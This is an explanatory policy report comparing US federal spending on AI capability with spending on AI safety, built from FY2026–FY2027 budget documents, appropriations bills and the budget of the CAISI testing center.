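# Why legislatures fund AI capability more than AI safety

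## What the question is and how legislatures spend money on AI

Governments spend most of their public money for artificial intelligence on making AI systems more capable, through chips, data centers, supercomputers and military projects. They spend much less on research and testing meant to keep those systems from causing serious harm. In the US budget request for fiscal year (FY) 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new office that would pay for AI supercomputers, for example, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. It asked for $27 million for CAISI, the government's AI testing center in the Commerce Department, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. The first request is about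 44 times the second.

Legislatures spend much more on AI computing than on testing, but the ratio does not by itself show that this is a mistake. Supercomputers are expensive, while testing is mostly labor. A city likewise spends far more on constructing buildings than on inspecting them, which does not prove that it inspects too little. To show a mistake, one would have to show that the next million dollars would do more good in testing than in computing, which is much harder than calculating the ratio.

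Another problem with the example is that it shows what a president wanted, and Congress has so far gone a different way. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains that the $1.2 billion was to come from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law, and that the House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill* confirms that the committee declined to fund the new office. But the same bill would put more money into the same kind of work. It would give the department's Office of Science $8.525 billion, $125 million more than the year before. A summary by the committee lists more support for high-performance computing, quantum computing and AI, including the Genesis Mission, a program to link the national laboratories' supercomputers,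 data and AI systems. Only a full count can show how typical the 44-to-1 figure is.

### Capability spending and safety spending

Capability spending means public money or tax relief that helps build, power or apply more capable AI systems. It includes funding for computing power, such as the supercomputers planned for Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratories. It also includes funding to apply AI to a task, such as the $115 million that Congress gave in 2025 to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for nuclear warheads, to speed up its national security work with AI.

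Safety spending means public money for research, testing and standards meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which aims to make systems do what people intend. It also clearly includes CAISI's tests of whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, and its guidance on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents while they train and evaluate AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose budget pays for CAISI, has published that guidance.

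The rest of NIST's AI work is harder to classify as safety or capability, because a good measure of reliability can both prevent an accident and help a company sell its product. The administration requested $73 million for AI measurement and standards at the agency, of which $27 million is for CAISI and $46 million is for this other work. If all $73 million counted as safety spending, the supercomputer request would be about 16 times as large as safety spending, rather than 44 times.

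CAISI's funding is not purely for safety either. The House Science Committee paper records that the administration justified its requested increase partly as a way to promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors." About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating the capabilities, weaknesses and security threats of American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of leading models, with the added aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values." The $27 million is therefore closer to an upper limit on the safety money in that budget line than to an estimate of it. The $1.2 billion is inexact too, since some of it would go to quantum computing. Budget documents show little besides the purpose of spending, so the definitions sort money by purpose and not by whether a given test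 ends up making the world safer.

### What CAISI does and why its name keeps changing

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the government's main point of contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines systems from rival countries for backdoors and assesses the state of international competition in AI. Its duties include guarding American technology against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, which few people would call safety work.

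The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, except where a statute fixes the wording. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, so only the labels change. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Reuters used that name on October 12 in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The FY2027 budget papers predate the new name, so they list the center's funding under CAISI.

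The US center for AI safety is small. It receives about $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the same story.

### How federal money reaches a program

By law the president must send Congress a budget request by the first Monday in February, though it often comes late (the FY2027 request arrived on April 3). Each agency then submits a justification that details its plans. These documents don't provide any funding. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a guide from Congress's research staff, describes the request as material that congressional committees analyze, hold hearings on and can change.

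An **authorization** is a separate kind of law that creates a program and may set a ceiling on its funding. It provides no money, and Congress doesn't have to appropriate any later. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $18.9 billion in FY2027 for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing. The administration requested about $4 billion, or 79% less. An authorization for AI research is therefore weak evidence that anyone will get to spend the money. Congress also sometimes appropriates money for a program that has no current authorization, and the appropriation then serves as the authorization.

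An **appropriation** is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually within one fiscal year. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have 12 subcommittees, each of which writes one bill. Normally a budget resolution sets a total for the committees, which they divide into a ceiling for each subcommittee. The subcommittee's chair presents a draft, and the subcommittee and then the full committee amend it before the bill goes to the floor. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so an annual funding bill generally needs support from both parties. Once the bill is law, the agency may not spend more than the sum, spend it on something else, or (with limited exceptions) decline to spend it.

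In the opening example, the Energy and Water subcommittees handle the supercomputer request and the Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees handle CAISI, each under a separate ceiling. Money saved by the first pair does not pass to the second unless the full committees redraw the ceilings. In practice, CAISI competes for money with the other agencies in its own bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* divides $81.06 billion among law enforcement, space exploration, weather satellites, scientific research and much else, and the committee set aside substantial extra money for the 2030 census because the Constitution requires one.

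An appropriations law typically gives a lump sum to a whole account. The committees explain how they want it spent in reports and a final explanatory statement, known as report language. Report language does not usually bind an agency in law, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to follow it anyway. For a small program, the real funding decision can be made there. CAISI's money comes from a NIST research account that held $1,249 million in FY2026, and a legislator who wanted to protect the center's share would probably do it in the report.

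A legislator can also direct money to a named local project through an earmark, which the House calls community project funding and the Senate calls congressionally directed spending. Recipients must be state or local governments or nonprofits, and disclosure rules apply. In FY2026, earmarks took up $405.3 million of the same NIST account, almost a third of it and 15 times what the administration now wants for CAISI. The committees decide each year which accounts are open to earmarks. For FY2027 they closed the Energy Department's accounts, so no member of Congress could have earmarked an AI supercomputer for a home district through the Energy and Water bill.

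**Continuing resolutions.** Since FY1977, Congress has passed every regular funding bill before the start of the fiscal year only four times, most recently for FY1997. When it is late, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that generally keeps agencies running at the previous year's rate. Most of these resolutions forbid new programs, apart from listed exceptions called anomalies. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reported that the House approved the current resolution on September 1. It runs until December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had still not completed the 12 regular bills on November 30. Mike Rounds, a senator on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Under the usual terms, the Energy Department's new AI office, which had no money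 in FY2026, could not start, and CAISI's funding would stay near $10 million instead of rising to $27 million.

### The two routes around the annual process

Some of the largest sums bypass this process through reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget and tax measures pass the Senate by simple majority. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. Those committees write the provisions, and Senate rules limit debate on the combined bill so that a minority cannot hold it up. The rules also exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so reconciliation is better suited to handing out money than to imposing rules such as a requirement that companies test their models.

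The reconciliation law of July 4, 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, provided the $115 million for AI in nuclear security mentioned above. It also gave the Energy Department $150 million to clean and organize scientific data for AI systems to use. Together these come to almost ten times the CAISI request, and no appropriations subcommittee had to fit them under its spending ceiling. The money can also last longer, so an agency can keep working through several years of stopgap budgets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration's $3.885 billion from the same law, most of it unrelated to AI, remains available through FY2029.

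The other route is the tax expenditure, which is support given as a tax credit or exemption. The federal credit for building chip factories is one example, and many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Once the provision is law it usually continues without an annual vote, and its cost depends on what companies do. Suppose a credit covers a quarter of the cost of a factory. A company that spends $4 billion costs the Treasury $1 billion, and if it decides to spend $8 billion the cost doubles, although no legislator has voted on anything in the meantime. This route suits capability spending much better than safety spending. A company with a large construction project has a tax bill to reduce, whereas a government testing center pays no tax and has no use for a credit. (A company's own safety research may qualify for general research tax breaks, so the route is not entirely closed.)

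### Lower risk as a public good

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. A lower risk of catastrophe fits this description well. If a CAISI test catches a model that would have helped someone make a biological weapon, and the developer fixes it before release, everyone the weapon might have reached is safer. That includes people in other countries who paid nothing for the test, and almost none of them will learn that it took place. The total benefit may be enormous, but it is diffuse. Each person's share is small and hard to see, so few people have a reason to write to a legislator about it. The benefits of a supercomputer at Oak Ridge are more concentrated, and the laboratory and the company that builds the machine know what they stand to gain. Interest-group theory starts from this difference. It cannot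 be the whole explanation, though, because national defense is the textbook public good and Congress funds it heavily. Safety's status as a public good is a reason to expect private companies to provide too little of it, even though they have some motive to avoid disasters, but it doesn't settle how much safety to buy.

The first step is to count the money legislatures spend on AI capability and on AI safety, including money that is hard to classify. The second is to trace each sum to where the decision was made, because an explanation that fits a subcommittee's bill may not fit a tax credit. The third is to identify who gains from each kind of spending and how they organize, and the fourth is to test the usual explanations (jobs, competition with China, the lack of a constituency for safety, and several others) against what legislators have done. Proposals to raise safety funding come last,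 because whether a remedy is likely to work depends on which of those explanations fit the evidence.

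## Counting what is spent on capability and on safety

The US government has no standard account of its AI spending, so comparing capability with safety means assembling figures from documents that agencies wrote for other purposes. The ledger below does this for FY2026 and FY2027. It marks each figure as appropriated, requested, proposed by a committee or announced, because these amounts can differ severalfold for the same program. None of the figures shows actual spending, because budget documents cover only what agencies may spend or would like to spend, and later spending accounts are usually not detailed enough to show AI separately.

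Only requests and proposals exist so far for FY2027 funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its bills until November 12. Final funding levels remained unsettled, with the stopgap law due to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

The Energy Department's figures come from its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which includes an AI "crosscut", a table of AI funding across every office in the department. The military figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Most of the figures for the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST come from the House Science Committee.

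| Side | Item | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Energy Department AI, all offices | $888.9 million appropriated | $1,969.0 million requested |
| Capability | NSF AI research | no estimate published | $655.2 million requested |
| Capability | National AI Research Resource | no separate sum | no separate sum |
| Capability | Military AI computing and projects | no comparable sum | $48.9 billion requested |
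| Capability | Military drones and autonomy | no comparable sum | $53.6 billion requested |
| Capability | CHIPS Act factory grants | $5 billion appropriated | none under the act |
| Capability | Chip investment tax credit | no fixed sum | no fixed sum |
| Capability | Genesis Mission | over $5 billion announced in July 2026, not split by year | (same announcement) |
| Safety | CAISI | up to $10 million appropriated | $27 million requested; up to $15 million proposed in the House |
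| Safety | All NIST AI work, including CAISI | $56.0 million appropriated | $73.0 million requested |
| Safety | NSF safety program | no separate sum | no separate sum |
| Safety | Military research on AI safety | no separate sum | no separate sum |

### What the capability figures cover

The Energy Department's total would more than double under the FY2027 request, but the proposed AI and quantum office accounts for the whole increase. Without the office's $1.2 billion, which the House committee left out of its bill, the request comes to $769 million, 13% less than the FY2026 total.

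The crosscut is broad. For FY2026 it includes $220 million for AI in nuclear weapons work, smaller sums for coal plants and fusion, and the cost of buying commercial AI tools. It is also incomplete, because ARPA-E, the department's agency for high-risk energy research, reported $117.5 million of AI projects in FY2025 but entered "TBD" for the next two years. The ledger leaves out the $265 million for AI in the 2025 reconciliation law because some of that money may already be in the crosscut.

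NSF published no estimate of its AI research spending for FY2026. The House Science Committee notes that the FY2027 request is below the FY2025 level, and Congress cut the agency's total budget by only 3% between FY2025 and FY2026, so the FY2026 figure is probably somewhat above $655 million. The FY2027 figure may also end up well above the request. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science funding, compares the administration's $3.96 billion request for the whole agency with $7 billion in the House bill, and quotes the House committee's direction that NSF prioritize AI and quantum computing.

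The National AI Research Resource is a plan for a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish it in law. That bill is an authorization, so it adds nothing to the ledger. (A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years.)

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated $39 billion in grants for chip factories over five fiscal years, including $5 billion in FY2026, the last of the five. The chip investment tax credit has no set annual amount. Congress set it at 25% of qualifying investment in 2022 and raised it to 35% in the 2025 reconciliation law.

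The military request is far larger than everything else counted here. It consists of $46 billion for AI computing, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence," $500 million for showcase AI projects, and $53.6 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. All of it is part of a $350 billion package of mandatory funding, which falls outside the annual appropriations bills, so Congress would have to pass a separate law to provide it.

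It is hard to tell how much of the drone money would go to AI. About $4.5 billion would pay for software and testing that let autonomous systems work together. The department would put $13.5 billion into logistics, $14.4 billion into defenses against enemy drones, $16.9 billion into buying unmanned systems and $4.3 billion into personnel, training and related support. An interceptor that shoots down a drone may contain little or no AI. The ratios below therefore separate the drone money from the $48.9 billion that the department labels as AI.

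### The Genesis Mission's money

In July 2026 the administration announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" for the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) names more than a dozen participating agencies but does not break down the sum by agency or year, or specify how much of it is new money.

Skinner (2026), writing for the research-policy group SSTI, collected the agencies' own announcements from the same day. The Energy Department named 278 projects that will share "up to" $5 billion. NSF awarded $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories and $83 million for data centers and planning grants, and opened a $100 million competition for AI datasets. The Department of War expected to commit over $200 million in FY2026 and over $1.3 billion in FY2027. These add up to about $7.1 billion,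 but the total mixes a maximum, a four-year award, a competition that had no winners yet and money that Congress had not yet appropriated.

The Energy Department's $5 billion share also looks odd beside its budget, because it equals more than five and a half years of the department's total AI spending at the FY2026 rate. The awards will either run for many years, draw on money that the crosscut doesn't count as AI, or fall well short of the maximum.

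Some of the money clearly funds existing work under a new name. The Energy Department says the whole research portfolio of its Office of Science is coordinated under the Genesis Mission, yet AI funding in that office would fall from $372.7 million in FY2026 to $370.4 million under the FY2027 request. Counting the Genesis Mission separately would therefore count a good deal of money twice, so the ratios below leave it out.

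### What the safety figures cover

CAISI's $10 million for FY2026 comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the appropriations act. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes the statement as providing "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. According to the text in the Congressional Record (2026), the act gives the statement the same effect as one from a House-Senate conference, so the ledger counts both sums as appropriated. The House Science Committee puts the enacted total for NIST's AI work at $56 million, and the ratios use that figure.

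For FY2027 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for CAISI. Less of the increase would go to safety than the total suggests, because the money must also cover a new grant program on hardware security and location verification for AI chips. Location verification lets officials check where a chip is, which is useful mainly for enforcing export controls. The committee also gave NIST several AI tasks without separate funding, including security guidance for open-source models within 180 days. The Senate's position is less clear, because Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI.

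In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the center's authorization to a much larger sum, $100 million, and then withdrew it.

NSF has run one program specifically for AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It started the program, worth about $20 million, in 2023 with help from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and took proposals in 2023 and 2024. The grants last several years, so some researchers may still be spending them. The House Science Committee's breakdown of the FY2027 request lists NSF's AI research as a single sum, with no line for the program or a successor. NSF may well fund safety research from its general AI money, but the budget figures don't show how much.

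The same difficulty arises with DARPA, the military's advanced research agency. Its AI Quantified program looks for mathematical guarantees of what AI systems can do, and its SABER program attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. Both could reduce the risk of serious accidents, but they are also meant to give commanders AI they can rely on in battle.

### Classifying research that serves both purposes

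Spending is hardest to classify when the research serves both safety and capability. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, can help an inspector find a dangerous tendency or help an engineer build a stronger system. Under a practical test, research counts as safety spending if it protects people from harm by AI systems or by people misusing them. Research that uses AI against some other harm is an application of AI and counts as capability spending.

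Under this test, the $51.5 million that the Energy Department had in FY2026 for AI in nuclear nonproliferation counts as capability spending. The work, which includes detecting signs of hidden weapons programs, could prevent a catastrophe, but not one caused by AI. The same reasoning applies to the Department of War's Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing project that Skinner puts at $30 million in FY2026 and $150 million in FY2027.

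Two Energy Department programs are still mixed. The cybersecurity office had $25.5 million in FY2026 for work that includes countering hostile uses of AI and running an AI testbed, but also using AI to make energy systems more secure. The Advanced Scientific Computing Research program had $117 million for AI. Part of that pays for ways to "benchmark, verify, and validate emerging AI capabilities," while other parts pay for faster training methods and new hardware. The department gives no split for either program, so any percentage would be a guess. The ratios below therefore include a version that counts both programs entirely as safety. This overstates safety spending but shows roughly how much the mixed cases could matter.

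### The ratio under three definitions

The calculation starts with civilian spending at the Energy Department and NSF, the two agencies whose AI research totals can be identified in the ledger. NSF's FY2026 estimate is missing, so the calculation uses the agency's FY2027 request of $655.2 million for that year. Capability spending then totals $1,544.1 million in FY2026 and $2,624.2 million in FY2027.

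The narrow definition of safety includes only CAISI, and the middle definition includes all of NIST's AI work. The broad definition adds the two mixed Energy Department programs to the NIST total and removes them from the capability total to avoid counting them twice.

| Definition of safety | FY2026, mostly appropriated ($ million) | FY2027, requested ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,544.1 ÷ 10 = 154 | 2,624.2 ÷ 27 = 97 |
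| Middle | 1,544.1 ÷ 56 = 28 | 2,624.2 ÷ 73 = 36 |
| Broad | 1,401.6 ÷ 198.5 = 7 | 2,486.9 ÷ 210.3 = 12 |

Spending on capability is at least seven times spending on safety under every definition. The size of the gap is much less certain, since the FY2026 ratio ranges from 7 to 154 depending on the definition.

Whether the administration's FY2027 request would widen or narrow the gap depends on the definition. The narrow ratio falls from its FY2026 level because CAISI's budget would nearly triple, but the middle ratio rises because the new supercomputers outweigh the increase at NIST. If Congress leaves out the $1.2 billion AI office and grants the rest of the request, the FY2027 ratios drop to 53, 20 and 6, and the gap narrows under all three definitions.

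The stand-in figure for NSF matters less. If the agency had $1 billion for AI research in FY2026, the middle ratio would be 34 instead of 28.

Military money affects the ratios far more than any of this. Adding the $48.9 billion that the Department of War labels as AI raises the FY2027 ratios to about 1,900 under the narrow definition, 700 under the middle one and 240 under the broad one. Adding the drone money as well raises them to about 3,900, 1,400 and 500. These ratios reflect what the administration requested and are a poor guide to what Congress will provide.

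They also omit whatever the military spends on making its own AI safe. DARPA's budget was about $4 billion in 2023, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), a think tank that argues for more federal spending on AI. If 5% of a budget that size went to AI safety, that would be $200 million, more than all the civilian safety money in the broad definition for FY2026. Adding it would cut that year's ratio from 7 to about 3.5. This comparison would be lopsided because it would include military spending on safety but not on capability, but it shows how much one unpublished number could change the civilian ratio. Against the full FY2027 request, which includes the military's AI and drone money, the same $200 million would lower the broad ratio only from about 500 to about 260.

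### Errors that spoil such counts

The most common mistake is probably comparing a request with an appropriation. The $1.2 billion requested for the new Energy Department office is 120 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, but 44 times CAISI's $27 million request. Comparing the two FY2026 appropriations gives a ratio of zero, because the office did not exist yet. CAISI alone has four figures from 2026 (the $10 million appropriation, the House committee's $15 million, the $27 million request and the withdrawn $100 million authorization), so an advocate can choose whichever best supports their argument.

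Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, described the FY2026 law as allotting "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI work, but the explanatory statement has "no less than." The $55 million is therefore a minimum, whereas under ARI's wording NIST could spend $20 million on AI and still comply. Another easy mistake is to add CAISI's $10 million to the $55 million, although the administration's budget treats the center as part of NIST's AI total.

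Comparing a multi-year sum with an annual budget exaggerates the difference in annual spending. The $5 billion for the Genesis Mission is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, but if the money were spread evenly over five years, the annual ratio would be 100 to 1. The error is larger for the $39 billion in CHIPS Act grants, which gives a ratio of 3,900 to 1, compared with 500 to 1 for the FY2026 portion. Readers can't make this correction for the military's drones, because the Department of War describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment," but the table that breaks it down has the heading FY2027.

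Relabeled money is harder to spot. The White House budget for FY2027 lists the $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers under "Investments," as part of a $4.7 billion increase, although the money would come from the 2021 infrastructure law. It belongs in a count of capability spending because it would be new money for AI, but citing it as growth in federal research spending would be wrong, since it would not be new money for the Energy Department as a whole.

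Counting all $5 billion of the FY2026 chip factory grants as AI money would raise the middle ratio from 28 to 117. But the CHIPS program also supports factories for ordinary chips. Texas Instruments, for example, won an award of up to $1.6 billion for plants making analog and embedded chips, which are used in cars and industrial equipment. If only a tenth of the $5 billion counted as AI money, the ratio would be about 37. There is no agreed percentage, partly because the same factory can make processors for phones one year and for data centers the next. It is therefore safest to report chip subsidies separately, as the ledger does.

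Public budgets don't show how much classified spending goes to capability or to safety. The Department of War gives no unclassified details of its $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence beyond the aim of accelerating "disruptive capabilities." That is 89 times the CAISI request. It is most likely capability spending, but a classified budget could also fund tests of whether AI systems can be hijacked or can help someone build a weapon. CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations of such risks, so the government may also do safety work that can't be counted from public records.

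The least useful figures are worldwide ratios that circulate without a source. Speakers on AI risk sometimes say that spending on more powerful AI exceeds spending on safe AI by 2,000 to 1, without giving the years, the countries or what counts as safety. That may be roughly right under some definitions, since the narrow ratio for the FY2027 request is close to it when the military's AI money is included. But the same request also yields 12 to 1 and 3,900 to 1, depending on what is counted, and it covers a single government with unusually detailed budgets. Nobody could check a global figure unless it specified what was counted for every country and for private companies.

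### Why the government has no standard AI account

SCSP ran into these problems in 2024, when it tried to track five years of federal AI research funding. It blamed the "absence of standardized, timely, and accurate reporting" of authorizations and appropriations, and added that stopgap budgets make it harder to track spending on individual programs. The work is also spread across the government, where SCSP counted over 200 AI research programs and 40 testbeds.

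The FY2027 documents suggest that little has improved, and even comparing two years' totals can mislead. Among Energy Department programs with figures for both years, AI funding rose by $237 million from FY2025 to FY2026. The department's crosscut shows a rise of only $120 million because its FY2025 total includes $117.5 million for ARPA-E, which is missing from the FY2026 total. NSF provided no FY2026 figure, although AI is one of the administration's stated research priorities.

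SCSP estimated that the government spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research and development in 2024. That is about twice the civilian capability figure used here for FY2026, in part because it covers more agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health and NASA. If spending were still at that level, the FY2026 ratio would be about 300 under the narrow definition and 54 under the middle one. SCSP cited the $3 billion as evidence that the government spends too little, since a national commission had recommended $32 billion. Its report had no separate total for safety.

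## Tracing where in the budget process each sum was decided

Appropriators set CAISI's budget every year and can freeze it by leaving the old figure in place. The cost of the tax credit for chip factories, by contrast, can grow by billions of dollars without any vote, and Congress would have to pass a new law to stop it. Part of the gap between capability and safety spending may therefore come from how the budget process sets each sum, whatever legislators think of its purpose.

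### CAISI's budget year by year

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023, early in FY2024. It received $10 million a year from FY2024 through FY2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. FY2027 has several competing figures, most of which provide no money.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Where the figure comes from | Provides money? |
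|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $10 million | Annual appropriation | Yes |
| FY2025 | $10 million | Full-year continuing resolution | Yes |
| FY2026 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement for the annual appropriation | Yes |
| FY2027 | $27 million | President's request | No |
| FY2027 | Up to $15 million | House Appropriations Committee report | Only if the final law follows it |
| FY2027 | $20 million | H.R. 9363, an authorization bill | No |
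| FY2027 | $100 million | Withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 | No |
| FY2027, through December 11 | About $10 million a year | Continuing resolution | Yes |

The flat budget in FY2025 is weak evidence of what legislators thought of CAISI, because Congress never finished a regular spending bill for that year. Instead, it passed a full-year continuing resolution that kept funding at the previous rate.

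Congress did write a full bill for FY2026. Negotiators released it on January 5, 2026, three months into the fiscal year, and it passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST's main research account grew by 46%, but all of the growth went to local projects. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). CAISI's funding stayed at $10 million. The same agreement included $30 million in NSF's budget for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource.

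The FY2026 statement sets a maximum for CAISI and a minimum of $55 million only for NIST's AI work as a whole. NIST could therefore have given CAISI $6 million, spent $49 million on its other AI research and stayed within both limits. Federal Budget IQ notes that agencies need the committees' approval before they cut a program listed in the statement. This offers some protection, but it is unclear how much when the listed sum is only a maximum.

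The House bill for FY2027 follows the same pattern. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) provides $1 billion for NIST's research account. It reserves $274.6 million of that for local projects, forbids NIST to move the money to any other purpose, and limits spending on official receptions to $5,000. The NIST paragraph gives no figure for CAISI, whose $15 million appears only in the committee's report.

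Money has not been the only limit on this work. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in FY2025 but committed just $38.2 million of it, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It had 81 AI positions that year and the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. NIST could keep the rest of the money, and it planned to commit $70.0 million in FY2026, about $14 million more than Congress appropriated for that year. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show whether CAISI underspent. The government-wide hiring freeze of 2025 probably explains part of the shortfall. Still, an appropriator who saw these figures could reasonably doubt that a larger budget would have produced more testing in FY2025.

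Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies, FedScoop reported. The senior scientists in the FY2027 request would earn about $144,000 to $169,000 a year.

### The $27 million request

NIST describes the FY2027 request as an increase of $16 million on CAISI's "existing base of $11 million," although Congress had allowed the center no more than $10 million. The budget submission doesn't explain the difference, but the arithmetic suggests an answer. Before an agency proposes any new work, it adjusts the previous year's budget for higher pay, health insurance and other costs. For NIST's AI work the adjustment came to $0.947 million, and the proposed expansion of CAISI came to $16.053 million. If CAISI's base is $10 million plus the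 whole adjustment, the total is exactly $27 million:

$10.000 million + $0.947 million + $16.053 million = $27.000 million

This would be a slightly odd way to do it, because the adjustment applies to all $56 million of NIST's AI work, and CAISI's proportional share would be only about $0.17 million. NIST may instead have already assigned CAISI $11 million in FY2026, since its AI total for that year was $56 million, $1 million above the required minimum of $55 million.

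NIST officials Gates and Szakal gave another total in June, when their slides showed CAISI's funding growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. They may have counted the adjustment twice by adding the full $17.0 million increase in AI funding to a base that already included the adjustment. The $1 million discrepancy is tiny by federal standards but equals a tenth of CAISI's current budget.

The increase would pay for 34 new positions. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier AI models in FY2027 with the extra money and four without it. By 2029, the gap widens to 12 reports a year with the money and five without. The number of reports is a crude measure of what the money would buy, because some of CAISI's testing never leads to a public report.

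CAISI's increase is the only program increase in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut nine other areas of laboratory research by a total of $145 million, including $29.5 million from quantum science and $52.9 million from basic measurement research. A committee that supported the CAISI increase but opposed those cuts would have to find money to reverse them, and the House committee was partly in that position.

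### What CAISI competes with

The House Appropriations Committee directed that quantum research at NIST receive "not less than" its FY2026 level, which NIST puts at $90 million. The administration had requested $62 million. The committee gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million in total, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested, so about $32 million less is left for their other work than under the administration's plan. That may be why CAISI's share of the House bill is $12 million below the request, but the committee did not give its reasons.

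The report also specifies sums for several smaller programs alongside CAISI: $25 million for forensic science, up to $8 million for training first responders to use drones, up to $7.56 million for wildfire research, and up to $6 million for standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Many of these projects serve a group that already wants the money, such as police laboratories or fire departments.

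CAISI competes for money with much larger programs in the same bill. The House subcommittee had $77.341 billion to divide, $670 million less than in FY2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. It still raised the FBI's main account by $746 million and the Drug Enforcement Administration's budget by $250 million, as the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* shows. It also added $215 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips. To make room, it cut NSF by $1.8 billion and NIST's laboratories by $119 million, although CAISI, which is part of NIST, could gain up to $5 million.

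The Senate committee has more to spend than its House counterpart. Its bill provides $81.1 billion, including $1.9 billion for the Census Bureau, compared with $1.5 billion for the bureau in the House bill. CAISI's final budget will depend partly on which chamber's total prevails.

Competition under a spending ceiling only partly explains CAISI's small budget, because the center costs so little. Raising its budget from $15 million to $100 million would take $85 million, or 11% of the FBI's proposed increase, which the subcommittee could afford if it wanted to. The constraint is tighter inside NIST, where $100 million would be almost 14% of the House's laboratory budget. An official who treats NIST's total as fixed would have to take the added money from NIST's other laboratories.

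### H.R. 9363 and the withdrawn amendment

H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from FY2027 through FY2032. That is more than House appropriators proposed for FY2027 but less than the president requested. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment for $100 million a year. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed and that the right figure should be clearer by the time the bill reached the House floor.

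The committee's leaders from both parties also wanted more than $20 million for CAISI, but the bill went forward at that amount. The Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill." Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

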